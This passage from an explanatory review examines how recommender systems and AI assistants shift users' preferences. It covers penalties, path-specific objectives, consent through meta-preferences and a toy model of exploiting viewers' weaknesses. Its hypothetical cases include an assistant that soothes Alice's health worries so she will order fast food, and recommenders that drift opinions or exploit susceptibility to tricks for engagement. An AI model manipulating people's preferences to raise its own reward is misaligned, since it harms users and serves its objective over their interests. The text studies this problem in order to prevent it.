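These examples are tiny, and the researchers designed them to make the standards fail, so they show that failures are possible but not how common they are. In them, the standards disagree even though we know everyone's preferences and how they change, so more accurate inference would not resolve the disagreements. Several standards also depend on what would happen if the system did nothing, and for a feed it isn't clear whether doing nothing means showing an empty page, a chronological list or random items.

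### Penalising change or removing the incentive

Carroll and colleagues propose a penalty that combines present preferences with initial ones and those formed under random recommendations. Such a penalty can reduce clicks, as in the example of the toy reader. Supportive articles alone would move her opinion from 0.2 to 0.6, with a click rate of 80 per cent. To keep her opinion at 0.2, the system would have to show about 60 per cent supportive and 40 per cent hostile articles, and her click rate would be 52 per cent.

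The strongest objection to penalties is that some people welcome the change. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) calls the reasoning behind the method promising but its execution lacking, because the method doesn't account for whether the user wanted her tastes to change. The penalty would work against a listener who uses a music service to learn to like jazz. Krueger and colleagues similarly prefer a system with no incentive to change people over one with an incentive to keep them the same, since people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments.

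Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to build a system of that kind. They call a part of the world delicate, as with political beliefs, if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Recommendations can affect clicks directly or by changing preferences. Their method rewards the system only for the direct effect, by scoring each recommendation as if preferences had stayed fixed or had changed as they would have under some default policy.

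They illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the path, and the agent can push him into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him in. With a path-specific objective, the agent calculates its reward as if he were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing him and goes the long way round. If he falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way.

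The method neither rewards nor penalises the system for changing people, so the system can still change them. For the toy reader, suppose we score every article as if her opinion stayed at 0.2. A supportive article still has a 60 per cent chance of a click and a hostile one 40 per cent, so the system keeps showing supportive articles and her opinion still drifts to 0.6. Using a random mix of supportive and hostile articles as the default doesn't help, because her opinion would then settle at 0.1 and supportive articles would still have a 55 per cent chance of a click, against 45 per cent for hostile ones.

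Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method, path-specific objectives, is safe only if the delicate part of the world is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. In the news simulation from Krueger and colleagues, the method slowed but did not stop the drift in users' interests, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users always became more interested in what they saw. When effects unfold over more than one step, experiments alone cannot supply the quantities the method needs, so the designer needs a model of how people change, as with a penalty.

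Short horizons have the same weakness. A supportive article is the most likely to get the next click, so a system that optimises only for that click also moves the reader to 0.6.

### Asking people what they want to want

Ashton and Franklin argue that only the user can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. They define a meta-preference as a preference about another preference. A guilty pleasure, for instance, is something a person likes but wishes she didn't. People can also want to acquire a taste, such as a liking for mushrooms, and may care how a change comes about. Someone might be happy to develop an interest in politics by reading widely, but object to a company creating that interest to sell advertisements.

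One proposal is that a recommender should predict how an item would change a user's preferences and ask for her consent before showing it, much as film ratings warn people about content. It could also show her what it has inferred, such as a new taste for 1970s musicals, and let her confirm this or dismiss it as an anomaly.

Asking for consent would protect the listener who wants to like jazz, but Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender might respond by changing people's meta-preferences. This is the strongest objection to asking, because a believer whom the system had persuaded to value being a believer would consent. Ashton and Franklin regard meta-preferences as more stable than ordinary preferences, though an event such as a chronic illness can alter them. How easily a recommender could alter them is an open question. Asking for consent also requires accurate forecasts of how each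 item will change someone.

Asking users what they want may affect their answers. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) discusses preference construction, in which interacting with a recommender helps shape the preferences it is meant to learn. Someone who has never thought about whether she wants to like jazz may form a view only when asked.

Language models make such questions much easier to ask. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models to Overcome Recommender System* (2025) describes assistants that use conversation to distinguish passing curiosity from lasting preferences and feed the answers into the ranking. But asking more questions also gives an assistant more opportunities to influence the replies.

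Users who withhold clicks to protect their opinions are showing that they object to being changed. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) finds that in some conditions, such a user is better off with a policy that adapts to opinion drift than with a fixed one, although she consumes less content. A platform that could recognise this behaviour would have evidence of a meta-preference without asking users.

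### Assistants and companions

Chat assistants raise the same problem when people make commitments to themselves. In another example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant can serve her present preference by ordering the food or her initial one by refusing. A system trained to maximise her future satisfaction might instead soothe her worries about her health until she was content to eat badly, which would be worse than either.

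*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which covers robots that adapt to their users, gives a similar example from rehabilitation. To keep a patient engaged, a robot might stick to exercises she finds comfortable and avoid harder ones that she needs. The paper accepts influence that serves the user's own goals, is transparent and leaves the user free to refuse. It also warns that evaluating such robots by engagement or acceptance rewards the outcomes that manipulation produces. The risk is greatest in long-term use, where small influences accumulate.

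*Constructive Alignment* (2026) points to people who become emotionally dependent on AI therapists and romantic partners. It argues that alignment research should measure and govern how AI systems affect the preferences people form, individually and across social networks, instead of asking only whether a system satisfies the preferences they already have. It is reasonable to broaden the question this way, but someone must still decide which forms of influence are acceptable.

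### Knowing what people fall for

Gorman and Armstrong ask what a system should be allowed to know about people. In their model, a recommender picks one of 1,000 new videos for a user each day and gets a reward if she watches it to the end. Five numbers describe how the video matches the things she cares about, such as genre and story. Another five describe its use of tricks, such as cliffhangers, to which she is more or less susceptible. The chance that she finishes the video is

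e^(−D² − T²)

where D is the distance between the video and her preferences, and T is the distance between its tricks and her weaknesses. A video she finishes is worth 10 − 100D² to her, compared with 0 for whatever else she might have done. She therefore benefits only if D² is below 0.1.

A recommender with access to both her preferences and her weaknesses gets her to finish the video about 77 per cent of the time, at an average value to her of −2.4. These figures are consistent, because a 77 per cent chance means that D² + T² is about 0.26, and if each term contributes half, a finished video is worth roughly −3. A recommender that picks the video she would like best gets her to finish it only 46 per cent of the time, but the average value to her is about +3.

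Gorman and Armstrong then compared recommenders that try to get a user to finish videos but start with partial knowledge of her. Knowing only her preferences and knowing only her weaknesses were equally useful for this goal. But the recommender that knew her preferences did her the least harm at first, because it had to offer something she liked, while the one that knew her weaknesses began by exploiting them as much as possible. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that knowledge of human irrationalities is more dangerous than knowledge of human values, and that a system should learn values directly instead of learning people's biases and deducing their values from behaviour.

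The ranking follows from the assumption that matching her preferences benefits her and matching her weaknesses does not. The finding that all these recommenders do harm depends on the number 10 in the formula. If a finished video were worth 20 − 100D², the recommender that knew everything would average about +5, and the one that served her preferences would still do better, averaging about +8.

The advantage of a recommender having no information about her weaknesses is also temporary. It learns them by observing which videos she finishes, and the value to her falls towards −2.4. In this model, the long-run value to her depends on the recommender's objective, not on its initial information.

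Their advice also conflicts with what Armstrong himself showed with Mindermann, that inferring preferences from behaviour requires assumptions about people's mistakes. Methods that try to separate what people value from what tempts them, such as the one by Agarwal and colleagues, have to estimate both. A company could use its estimate of a user's temptations either to protect her from them or to keep her watching.

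### A system that ignores change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* argues that most systems that interact with people will affect their preferences, whether or not anyone intends it. A recommender with no model of how people change could not plan to change them, but it may still do so, so leaving out the model is not necessarily safer. The paper compares ignoring this influence to assuming that a decision procedure is fair as long as it does not look at race or sex, although other data may carry the same information.

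A recommender can change people's preferences even if it treats them as fixed. The recommender that Lankireddy and colleagues studied treated preferences as fixed and could still polarise them. Franklin and colleagues warn that because behaviour and preferences affect each other, a commercial recommender that nudges people to consume something can start a runaway loop. This can happen even if the system never represents their preferences as changeable.

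*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that personalised assistants have the same problem when they target a user's currently inferred preferences, because they fail to allow for changes in the user or in society. If the assistant caused some of the change, updating the estimate more often would not help, because each new estimate would treat the assistant's influence as the user's own preference. For example, Bob's assistant could retrain every day and correctly find that he wants more conspiracy videos, even if its own recommendations had led him to want them.
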